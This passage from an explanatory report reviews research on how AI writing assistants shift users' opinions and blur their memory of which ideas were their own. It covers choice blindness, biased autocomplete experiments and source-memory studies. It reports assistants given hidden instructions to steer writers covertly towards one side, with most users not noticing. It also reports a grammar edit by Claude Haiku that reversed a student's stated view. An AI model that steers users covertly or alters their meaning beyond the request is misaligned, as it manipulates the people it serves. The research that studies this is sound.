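*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019) looked for traits that protect people from choice blindness. Its 118 participants answered questions on 12 political issues and then explained six of their answers, three of which the software had reversed. They corrected 58.4% of the reversals. The study also measured how important each issue was to participants, how committed they were to their views, their political involvement, their enjoyment of hard thinking and their wish to be consistent, but only the extremity of the original answer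 predicted correction. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit from commitment or political involvement, but neither offers strong protection.

Even among the people who corrected an answer, hardly anyone suspected that the researchers had altered it. In interviews in Strandberg's thesis, they gave three explanations about equally often. Some thought they had misread the question or the scale, and others blamed the tablet. The remaining 29% believed they had spontaneously changed their minds, so they corrected the false answer while still accepting that it had once been theirs.

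### Defending a view one knows is not one's own

All these experiments depend on deception, whereas someone who uses an AI assistant generally knows which words the assistant wrote. Olson, Artenie and colleagues, in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, tested whether the deception is necessary. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 145 students. The topic was experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when they might be useful.

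After a baseline questionnaire, the researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Each student explained three answers. The control group explained their own. A second group explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% of the students in this group didn't notice. The third group explained answers altered in the same way, but knew that these were hypothetical.

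A week later, both the deceived group and the informed group reported less avoidance on the altered questions, and the difference between the groups was not large. Olson and colleagues suggest that people move towards an answer both because they believe they gave it and because they have explained it, whether or not it was theirs. The effect of explaining would fit older research on self-persuasion. In a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, people who argued aloud for a forecast, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, moved towards it more than people who did not argue for it.

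This result matters a great deal for AI assistants, but the study was fairly small. With 145 students across three groups, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the deceived and the informed students, so it doesn't show that deception adds nothing. The altered answers also always pointed in a direction that most people would consider healthier, and students may be more willing to talk themselves into facing unpleasant experiences than into accepting a tax they dislike. The change didn't spread to other questions on the same scale, or to life satisfaction or depression.

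### Altered witness reports

Some researchers have altered people's reports of facts instead of their opinions. Strandberg describes a 2018 experiment in which Cochran, Loftus and colleagues showed people pictures of crimes, then asked them to recall details or identify a suspect. The researchers secretly changed these reports. When people accepted a changed report, their memory of the crime changed too, an effect psychologists call memory blindness. This is more troubling than a changed taste in faces, because a witness who adopts the altered version is wrong about what happened.

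Pärnamets and colleagues point out that the evidence on memory is mixed. In one experiment, people reported past misdeeds, such as cheating on a test. They noticed about 85% of the changes made to their reports, but later repeated many of the changes they had missed. In another experiment, false feedback about ratings of faces did not make people worse at recalling their original ratings.

Chatbots can also distort memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* covers research by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues on chatbots that insert small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. The chatbot introduced its own false information rather than showing people an altered version of something they had said.

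### How far the comparison with AI holds

Assistants sometimes do almost exactly what the Lund tablet did, as when Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed a student's verdict on self-driving cars. A student who had asked only for corrections would expect the edited text to keep the draft's meaning. Choice blindness is therefore a close comparison for requests to correct or polish a text. It gives good reason to think people would miss some reversals of views they had written down, though the rate could be very different from the one on the tablet.

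Elaboration resembles these experiments less closely, because the vacancy tax in the plan for the empty shops contradicts no earlier answer from the user. That should make the tax easier to accept, since people caught false answers mainly where their own had been strong, and someone with no answer has nothing to compare the new one with. But it also makes acceptance less worrying. The user who accepts the tax gains a view they might have reached unaided, whereas a participant whose mark moved from 80 to 25 lost one, at least for a while. The high acceptance rates in these experiments are therefore not evidence that people who accept an assistant's additions are mistaken about what they want.

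The parking example falls between these cases, because the user had a view but hadn't typed it. Like the participants, they can notice that the plan conflicts with their view, but they hadn't just marked that view on a scale, so it may be less fresh in their mind.

The experimenters also hid the original answer every time, under a sleeve, a strip of paper or a new mark on a screen. An assistant's user can scroll up to what they first wrote, and knows who wrote what. Strandberg and colleagues consider the false belief "I said this" central to the shift they measured, and a transcript should make that belief harder to form. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people in the 2005 experiment would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. A user who looks carefully for changes is therefore much better protected than the participants were.

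But that protection depends on the user checking, and most writers in the British experiment barely edited the AI's paragraph. Participants using the tablet had only one mark on one line to check, with a button beside it, and still left half of the false answers uncorrected. The car-free street is harder to notice in a page-long plan, among several reasonable proposals. Scrolling up wouldn't help much, since the user never typed their view on parking.

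Knowing that the assistant wrote the plan may also protect people less than it seems to, if Olson and colleagues are right that explaining a view moves people even when they know it isn't theirs. Someone who reads and accepts a plan starts explaining it only when they write to the council or a neighbour asks why the street should close. If the Lund results carry over, their opinion would move most then, when they are no longer comparing the plan with what they originally wanted. An assistant also supplies reasons for the view, which the Lund experimenters took care not to do. Strandberg and colleagues expected extra arguments to push people further towards a false answer, but they did not test this.

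A direct test of this would have an assistant alter a person's own statement without telling them, then ask them to explain or defend the result. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. The closest is by Wu, who recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI replies, as raters do when developers train assistants. After four of each person's 20 choices, he showed them the rejected reply on the next page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice.

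Participants objected to only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but praised the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate when shown it instead. Wu counted only explicit objections, though, and nine participants who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

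Wu's participants judged other people's conversations with a chatbot and had no stake in either reply. People would probably catch more changes to something they had written and cared about, as they did with moral and political answers. But Wu's participants each compared two short replies and had to write about the one they were shown, which is closer attention than many people give to a long answer from an assistant.

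## How writing with suggestions moves a writer's views

Participants in the Lund experiments moved towards answers they wrongly believed they had given. A group led from Cornell University has looked for a similar effect without swapping anyone's answers. Its participants wrote with an AI assistant that offered suggestions as they typed, all of which they could ignore. The researchers then measured attitude shift, the change in a person's reported view relative to either their own earlier answer or a control group.

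### An assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that worked like email autocomplete. When the writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested at least two sentences in grey text that appeared letter by letter. The writer could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

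Half the assistants argued that social media is good for society and half that it is bad. The researchers set each assistant's position by adding a hidden instruction before the writer's text each time the software sent it to GPT-3. In early trials, GPT-3 still followed the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Even then, the writer's own words had some influence. Raters placed 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested on the intended side, but only 62% of the endings it proposed for sentences the writer had begun.

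Independent judges labelled every sentence in the finished posts. People writing alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences against it and 28% in favour. Writers with either assistant were about twice as likely to argue that assistant's side. These estimates come from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" is best read as doubled odds. Doubled odds would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44% with the favourable assistant.

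Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and this explains some of the difference. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), posts written in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, while those that took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20. Participants also typed 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions.

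After writing, participants answered survey questions, including whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Across all the answers, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual conventions of psychology, but they came from about four minutes of writing.

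Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because answering might have committed them to a view. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before taking part. The assistants had affected these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation, so the answers are an imperfect record of participants' original opinions.

Few participants noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Among those whose view it supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. In the first group, 34% agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20% of the second.

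### The same arguments in a list

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The first tested whether reading new arguments could alone explain the change in people's views.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without the assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, to disguise its purpose. Answers ran from 1 ("no")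 through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, about an eighth of the distance between "no" and "yes". That average could mean that half the writers moved one step, say from "not sure" towards "yes", and the rest didn't move, or that a minority moved much further. Either way, few people are likely to have gone from one end of the scale to the other. The group that read the list shifted less than the group that wrote with the assistant.

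The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Weeks before the writing task, the researchers recorded each participant's opinion on the topic they would write about, which was the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant typed "In my view", it proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

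The earlier answers matter because a gap between two groups can come from a change in the control group. Here the control group's opinions stayed the same, while those of the people with the assistant moved towards its side. The effect also held on subjects that Americans have argued about for decades. Jakesch and colleagues had avoided such subjects because they thought entrenched views might interfere. As in 2023, most people didn't notice the influence. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking.

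### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people with the assistant didn't accept a single suggested word. They too ended up closer to the assistant's position than the control group did.

These people chose to accept no suggestions, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. The most likely difference is that they started out less favourable to testing than the average participant, since people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. If so, the comparison with the control group understates how far they moved.

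*Reactive Writers* suggests how a rejected suggestion can have this effect. The researchers, several of whom worked on both Cornell studies, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant. They played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. Several writers said the suggestion appeared before they had finished a thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading", said one. They were deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

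Some participants accepted suggestions with little scrutiny. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another liked the first few suggestions and began accepting later ones without reading them to the end. Participants who disagreed with the assistant still wrote about the subjects it chose, because they felt provoked into arguing against its points. One participant was sure the assistant had had no influence because they had rejected some of its suggestions.

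The researchers also analysed keystroke records from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions. Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, yet they finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Much of the time they saved on typing went into reading and judging suggestions. When the assistant had made at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, the odds that the essay mentioned it were about four times higher. When the researchers counted only words the writer had typed, the odds were still 1.65 times higher.

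Some of that association must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so a person already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. But people given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people given the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Their prior interests can't explain that difference, because the researchers had assigned the assistants at random. A person who accepted no suggestions may therefore still have spent several minutes putting the assistant's points into their own words, or answering them.

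### Why warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. The warning seems to have been more pointed than the notices on commercial assistants that they can make mistakes, to which Science News compares it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that participants heard that the AI would be, or had been, biased.

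The researchers had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones had helped people resist misinformation. But people on guard against misinformation look for false statements, and a biased assistant needn't make any. A sentence about teenagers and online bullying can be true, so a warned writer who checks it will find nothing wrong. The bias lies in which true points the assistant includes, and a writer can notice it only by thinking of the ones it left out. Telling the writer about the bias afterwards helps only if they go back and think the question through again.

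The experiment divided about 1,100 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from warning people. But its results make it unlikely that a simple warning removes most of the effect. The warning in the British experiment had no effect on editing either.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Psychologists still disagree about why arguing for a position moves people towards it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that three explanations could account for the results and that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them.

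According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict. A person who opposes standardised testing and has just written an essay in favour of it can't undo having written it, so they reduce the discomfort by becoming less opposed. On this theory it matters that they wrote freely, because someone who was following orders can explain the essay by saying they were told to write it.

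The Lund researchers explain their results with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their views from their behaviour and involves no discomfort. Here, that behaviour would be the essay they have just written.

In biased scanning, which requires neither discomfort nor inference, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind. When a survey question follows a few minutes later, the person recalls those arguments most easily, and so answers honestly but from an unbalanced set of considerations.

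None of these theories was devised with AI assistants in mind, so some of the predictions below are inferences.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | Effect of a warning before writing | People who accept no suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Those who freely wrote against a view they held | Smaller shift, since they can blame the assistant | No shift if they wrote what they already believed |
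| Self-perception | Those with weak or unclear views | Smaller shift, since the text reveals less about them | No shift unless their own text leans the assistant's way |
| Biased scanning | Those who thought most about one side | Little change unless it makes them think of the other side | Shift, if the suggestions directed their thinking |

On the last two columns, the results fit biased scanning best, because the warnings failed and people who accepted no suggestions still changed their views. It would also explain why the students in Olson and colleagues' experiment moved towards answers they knew were hypothetical, since they too had spent time thinking of reasons for those answers.

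The other two explanations, self-perception and dissonance, are still possible in weaker forms. A writer who rejects every suggestion may still write a more favourable essay than they otherwise would have, and could then infer a view from it or feel a conflict with it. A warned writer may have believed that the assistant was biased but that they had resisted it, so they could not blame it for what they wrote. More than one process could also be involved, with dissonance mainly affecting people who opposed the assistant's position and self-perception mainly affecting people who had no view.

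Jakesch and colleagues considered two further possibilities. One is that people go along with an assistant out of politeness or deference, as they might with a human co-author. Participants did credit the assistant with expertise, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it had none, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree. The other possibility is that new information persuaded them in the ordinary way. The researchers doubted that this was the full explanation because posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should change people's minds gradually. That reasoning is weak because a writer who accepts a suggestion in the first sentence tilts the post immediately, even if their opinion changes later or not at all.

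### A classic experiment in 39 laboratories

Dissonance has long been the textbook explanation for why writing changes views, and much of the evidence comes from induced-compliance experiments. In these, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse (high choice) and instruct the others to write (low choice). If dissonance is responsible, the high-choice group should change its opinion more, because its members can't say they were just following instructions.

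In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 study in which students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote in favour of one. That study had ten people in each group and reported a difference of 2.40 standard deviations. Typical effects in social psychology are below half a standard deviation, so such a large difference in so small a sample was reason to doubt the result.

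The new study found no significant difference between people given high and low choice to refuse the writing task. But people in both groups who had argued against their own opinion ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than people who had written a neutral essay.

Defenders of dissonance theory point out that participants in the low-choice group rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In that case, the two groups received much the same treatment. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, respond that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and their authors still took the results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that among people who wrote against their own opinion, those who felt freer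 changed their views more. Sleegers and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. Someone with a firm opinion may both resent the task and refuse to change their mind.

They tested only one of the methods psychologists use to study the theory, so they don't claim to have disproved it. But they show that the older evidence is weak. Most of the earlier studies in their survey had fewer than 25 people per group, and none had a preregistered plan.

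People who write with an AI assistant are free to reject its suggestions, and participants in *Reactive Writers* often gave this as the reason they weren't worried. That freedom makes the shift in their views larger if dissonance theory is right, and makes little difference if the replication is right. Neither result suggests that being free to refuse protects writers by itself. The replication does weaken one argument in *Reactive Writers*, which uses theories of self-persuasion to suggest that a strong sense of control helps explain the assistant's influence.

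The replication's participants changed their views without any machine suggesting sentences to them, so this kind of shift can happen without AI. An assistant changes how easily a person comes to write for one side. The laboratories had to ask people to argue against their own opinion, whereas the Cornell participants only had to keep agreeing with sentences that "weren't wrong".

### Is this just learning?

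If the assistant points out that the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment, the writer has heard a real argument against the death penalty, perhaps one they had never considered. People should change their minds when they hear a good reason to, and few would call it manipulation if the reason came from a friend or a newspaper.

In the first experiment, people who read the AI's arguments in a fixed list shifted their views less than people who wrote with the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reasonably conclude that part of the influence comes from getting people to include one-sided views in their own writing, so seeing the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

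The comparison doesn't show that the extra shift was illegitimate, though. The suggestion group may have taken in more of the assistant's arguments. The list group saw them all at once, before they had begun to think about their essay, and may have skimmed them. Each suggestion appeared alone, when the writer was looking for something to say, and fit the sentence they were writing. A good tutor does something similar, and we don't usually object that the pupil learned more than they would have from a handout. To test this explanation, researchers would have to make the list group engage with each argument as closely as the suggestion group did, for instance by putting each one into their own words.

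The failed warnings fit this more innocent account well. An argument from a biased source can still be sound, so a warned writer who finds it convincing isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Participants' own accounts fit less well with the idea that they learned from the assistant. People who have learned something important can usually say what it was, yet most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Their denials don't prove that no learning took place, because people are poor judges of why they hold their views. Choice blindness experiments show this when participants confabulate reasons. But the denials do mean that these writers couldn't ask where a new argument came from and what the other side would say, as people normally do.

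The one-sidedness is the more serious problem because three-quarters of the writers thought they were getting both sides. Even if every argument they met was sound, they had no reason to look for the missing ones. Readers of a newspaper column, by contrast, generally know they are getting one side and can look for the other.

### How long it lasts, and whether ordinary assistants do it

The Cornell studies all surveyed participants shortly after the writing task, so nobody knows how much of the shift was left a month later. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they found was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of advertising. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, the shift had partly faded after a week, even though participants believed the false answer had been their own. That belief may have made the effect more durable than any shift an autocomplete tool produces.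 If biased scanning causes the shift, it should also fade as the arguments become harder to recall. But the Cornell participants used the assistant once for a few minutes, and many people now use one every day. Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of repeated use add up.

A temporary shift can still matter if the person acts before it fades. The user with the empty shops, for example, might send the plan to the council that same afternoon.

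The researchers also built their assistants to be biased, which limits the results more than anything else does. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know what such a tool could do in principle. They needed two hidden instructions to keep GPT-3's suggestions on one side, which suggests that without them the suggestions would often have supported the writer's own view. *Reactive Writers* therefore limits its strongest conclusions to assistants that offer opinionated suggestions. An ordinary assistant also has leanings, as the study of rewritten social media posts showed, but they are usually weaker and vary from topic to topic. That study measured changes in the posts, not in their writers' beliefs. An unintended leaning in the text could plausibly change the user's opinion, but these experiments don't demonstrate that it does.

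The models are also several generations old. Interviewees said they accepted GPT-3's sentences partly because they were polished, and one took the polish as a sign of expertise. Current models write far better, so if polish matters, the effect could be larger now.

### When the user starts with a vague view

When writers argued strongly, their own words shifted GPT-3's suggestions away from the side it was meant to favor. A firm view therefore offers some protection even before the writer judges any suggestions, because it changes what the assistant proposes. A vague message gives the assistant much less to follow. "Our town should do something about the empty shops" doesn't point towards landlords or away from them, so the direction comes from the model.

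The explanations disagree about how much a suggestion should affect a writer who had no prior opinion. Dissonance requires a conflict with an existing view, so on that theory a person with no opinion about a vacancy tax should hardly be affected by accepting a suggestion about one. Self-perception and biased scanning both predict a large effect, the first because people rely most on their own behaviour when they have little else to go on, and the second because someone who has never thought about vacant property has few competing considerations to recall. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, reviews evidence that supports the latter two, showing that weaker attitudes are easier to change than entrenched ones.

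The word "shift" is awkward for a user who starts with a vague idea. The second Cornell experiment could compare each person's opinion on fracking with the one they had given weeks before. The user with the empty shops, asked about vacancy taxes weeks before, would have said "not sure". People also move from "not sure" to "yes" when they make up their own minds, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the assistant's influence from ordinary reflection. Comparing people who began with the same vague idea but received different plans would reveal that influence. If those who read about a vacancy tax came to favour taxes, and those who read about grants for landlords came to favour grants, the plans would have determined their views.

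A plan can shift a user's views without deliberate bias, because any plan of reasonable length brings some considerations to mind and leaves out others. *Reactive Writers* compares the effect to agenda-setting, the long-standing finding that news coverage influences which issues people think about more reliably than what they think of them. The plan for the empty shops covers rents, taxes, leases and a car-free street over a page but doesn't mention parking. A user who is busy deciding whether they agree with those ideas may never consider parking.

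A page-long plan is also longer than an autocomplete suggestion, which may give it more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced the opinions people expressed more than shorter ones did. But a user who asks for a plan and reads it hasn't written anything. They are closer to the people who read the fixed list, whose views moved less. On this evidence, the plan's influence should grow when the user starts to work on it.

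Work of that kind looks like taking ownership. One participant in *Reactive Writers* accepted a suggestion that social media connects people all over the world, found it too generic, and then explained from personal experience why it was true. The user with the empty shops might do the same with the section on cheap leases by adding a story about a friend who gave up on opening a bakery because of the rent. The user's own story would make the plan more accurate and persuasive. It would also give them a personal reason to believe the assistant's claim, and they will probably remember the story long after they forget that the assistant brought up the leases.

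## Remembering where an idea came from

Forgetting who brought up the leases is a failure of source memory. Memory of the idea itself, which psychologists call item memory, often survives when source memory is lost.

Most research on these failures uses the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and two colleagues set out in 1993. According to this framework, people infer where an idea came from using the qualities of the memory, because memories aren't labelled with their source. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists the main qualities: sights and sounds, time and place, the feelings that went with the idea, and traces of the mental work that produced it. Someone who remembers hearing a colleague suggest the idea credits the colleague, while someone who remembers struggling towards it believes it was their own. People mostly make these judgments quickly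 and without noticing, but they can also check deliberately, for instance by asking whether they knew enough at the time to have thought of the idea.

People are more likely to mistake where an idea came from when their memories from different sources resemble each other. A user reads an assistant's suggestions on the same screen as their own words, within the same half hour and often in the same document, and can edit them immediately. A week later, the user may remember little that marks the vacancy tax as somebody else's idea. People then judge by how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, which is poor evidence of its origin.

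The framework also suggests how the user could come to believe they thought of the car-free street on holiday. A memory of walking through a town without cars has sights, a place and a mood, which one line in a page-long plan lacks. When the neighbour asks where the idea came from, the holiday therefore seems a more convincing source than the plan.

### Unconscious plagiarism

When someone presents another person's idea as their own without realising it, psychologists speak of unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia.

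People mistake others' ideas for their own even when researchers pay them to avoid it. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of experiments, concludes that the most plausible explanation is source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory came from.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised the standard test of unintentional plagiarism in 1989. Members of a group take turns producing ideas aloud. Later, each member tries to list only the ideas they contributed, and then to think of new ones that nobody has mentioned. It counts as plagiarism if they list another member's idea as their own or offer an old idea as a new one. Brown and Murphy found that people claimed others' ideas in 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

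Their participants had to list as many ideas as they had originally contributed. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that this rule may lead people to fill gaps with answers they know are someone else's. Many later studies therefore let participants leave blanks.

People can also plagiarise from a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. But the two studies used different tasks, so this doesn't show that people are worse at keeping track of a computer's contributions than a person's.

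### Improving an idea and imagining it

Few people steal an idea they heard once and never thought about again, so Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect, psychologists at the University of Plymouth, studied what people do with an idea between hearing it and recalling it. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005), participants first produced ideas in the usual way, then imagined and rated a quarter of the group's ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did nothing with the rest.

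A week later, participants were equally good at recalling ideas they had imagined and ideas they had improved. Improving an idea made them more likely to falsely claim it as their own, but imagining it did not. A financial reward for avoiding plagiarism did not change this pattern.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) looked for the reason. In their first experiment, groups of four students each thought of four unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. In the second, the task was to suggest ways to improve their course, the university's facilities, the city centre and student life. Immediately afterwards, participants took some of the ideas and wrote three improvements to each that would make them more likely to use it themselves. For other ideas, they wrote three improvements that would suit someone over 65. They imagined a third set and rated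 how easy each idea was to picture and how well it would work.

A week later, participants listed their own original ideas, with instructions not to guess. The table shows how many of other people's ideas the average participant listed as their own, and what share of all the listed ideas these were. Twenty-seven people completed the first experiment and 29 the second.

| What participants had done with the idea | False claims per person (first / second experiment) | Share of listed ideas that were someone else's (first / second experiment) |
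|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 / 0.62 | 15.6% / 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 0.50 / 0.66 | 15.6% / 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 1.37 / 1.59 | 36.6% / 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 1.35 / 1.59 | 36.2% / 41.1% |

In a full group, each row covers 12 ideas from other people, so participants claimed only about one in eight of the ideas they had improved. Improving an idea still raised the number of false claims fivefold in the first experiment. False claims rose less steeply as a share of the ideas people listed, because people also remembered more of their own ideas after working on them.

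Perfect and Stark attribute the effect to the kind of mental work involved. Thinking of an improvement is much like thinking of an idea, so it leaves a similar trace in memory. A week later, people take that trace as a sign that the idea was theirs. Imagining the idea leaves a mental picture, which they don't mistake for a memory of inventing it.

Personal relevance did not matter, since people claimed the ideas they had improved for an older person just as often. In the example of the empty shops, working out how the cheap leases could help a stranger's business might therefore be as likely as the bakery story to lead the user to claim the idea.

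Quality doesn't explain the effect either. In a 2008 experiment, Perfect and Stark told participants that judges had rated their ideas, and used these invented ratings to decide how many improvements each idea needed. The number of improvements predicted false claims, but the ratings didn't. In 2009, Perfect and two colleagues had an actor pose as an expert or a novice, which made no difference to how often participants claimed the actor's ideas as their own. Both the ratings and the supposed expertise did affect how often people later offered old ideas as new ones. An assistant's apparent authority could therefore affect how often users repeat old ideas when they try to think of new ones, even if it doesn't affect what they remember contributing.

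Repetition and delay make the effect stronger. Perfect and Stark report that people who improved an idea twice made up to 13 times as many false claims as people who had done nothing with it.

### Receiving an idea that someone else has improved

An improved idea also has more detail than the original, and that detail might itself have caused the false claims. To test this, Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, had one participant improve an idea in three ways, then had another imagine and rate the improved version. The second participant had the detailed idea in mind but had not produced any of the detail. A week later, these participants falsely claimed the improved ideas no more often than ideas they had not seen again. People falsely claimed ideas at a high rate only when they had improved the ideas themselves.

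This result suggests that reading the plan for the empty shops, or even picturing the main street without cars, shouldn't by itself make the user think they invented the proposals. That mistake becomes more likely once they work on the plan, for example by rewriting the section on leases, finding an answer to a likely objection or adapting the tax to the town's budget. Careful users do these things, and most advice on using AI well recommends them.

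The comparison has limits. Stark and Perfect asked who had thought of the original idea, which always came from a member of the group. An assistant's user starts with their own idea, and the assistant adds the details. The experiments didn't test whether participants also claimed someone else's improvements. They were also small, and people care less about a use for a brick than about a plan for their town.

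### Giving ideas away

Brown and Murphy's test can detect when people claim others' ideas, but not when they credit their own ideas to others. Hollins and colleagues added a task in which participants listed their partner's answers. In their first experiment, 40 students working in pairs thought of words beginning with given letters. The students mistakenly credited their own words to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's words as their own.

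This happens because people remember their own answers better, so these come to mind more often during either task, not because people are generous by nature. When Hollins and colleagues instead measured errors as a share of the answers people recalled, they found no reliable bias in either direction. In a later experiment with 19 people, participants gave away 17.2% of their own recalled answers after a week and claimed 22.1% of their partner's, but the difference was not significant.

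Improving ideas can change which mistake people make more often. Hollins and colleagues describe the 2009 experiment with the supposed expert, in which participants had improved half the ideas. When participants hadn't improved the ideas, they credited their own to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. Claiming their partner's ideas was the more common mistake when they had improved them.

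### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues studied these questions with AI assistants. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant gave five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or help older people remember their medicine. Each idea was one to three keywords long. Participants worked alone on half the problems and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

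This produced four combinations, because either the participant or the chatbot could supply the idea, and either could supply the sentence. The software required participants working with the chatbot to paste its text into the answer box and let them change it only by deleting parts, while it blocked those working alone from pasting anything.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

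Participants recognised about 98% of their sentences when they had done everything themselves and 88% when AI had helped with both steps. They had much more trouble remembering where the ideas came from. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and "AI" means the participant working with the chatbot.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
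|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When participants had expanded an AI-supported idea in their own words, they claimed the idea as theirs in 62.3% of cases. They correctly credited AI in the other 37.7%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When AI had also written the sentence, they claimed the idea in 20.7% of cases.

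The same thing happened with ideas that participants had thought of themselves. They claimed 92.4% of these when they had also written the sentence, but only 64.0% when AI had written it. On average, having written the sentence made people about 35 percentage points more likely to claim the idea, almost as large an effect as having thought of it, which made them about 37 points more likely.

Perfect and Stark's work offers one explanation. Turning "resilient infrastructure" into a sentence about tough buildings and roads takes some invention, and people may later mistake that effort for having had the idea. But participants may also have judged from the sentence in front of them, assuming that the idea was theirs if the sentence sounded like their own writing. More than half mentioned using clues such as tone, grammar, length or British spelling.

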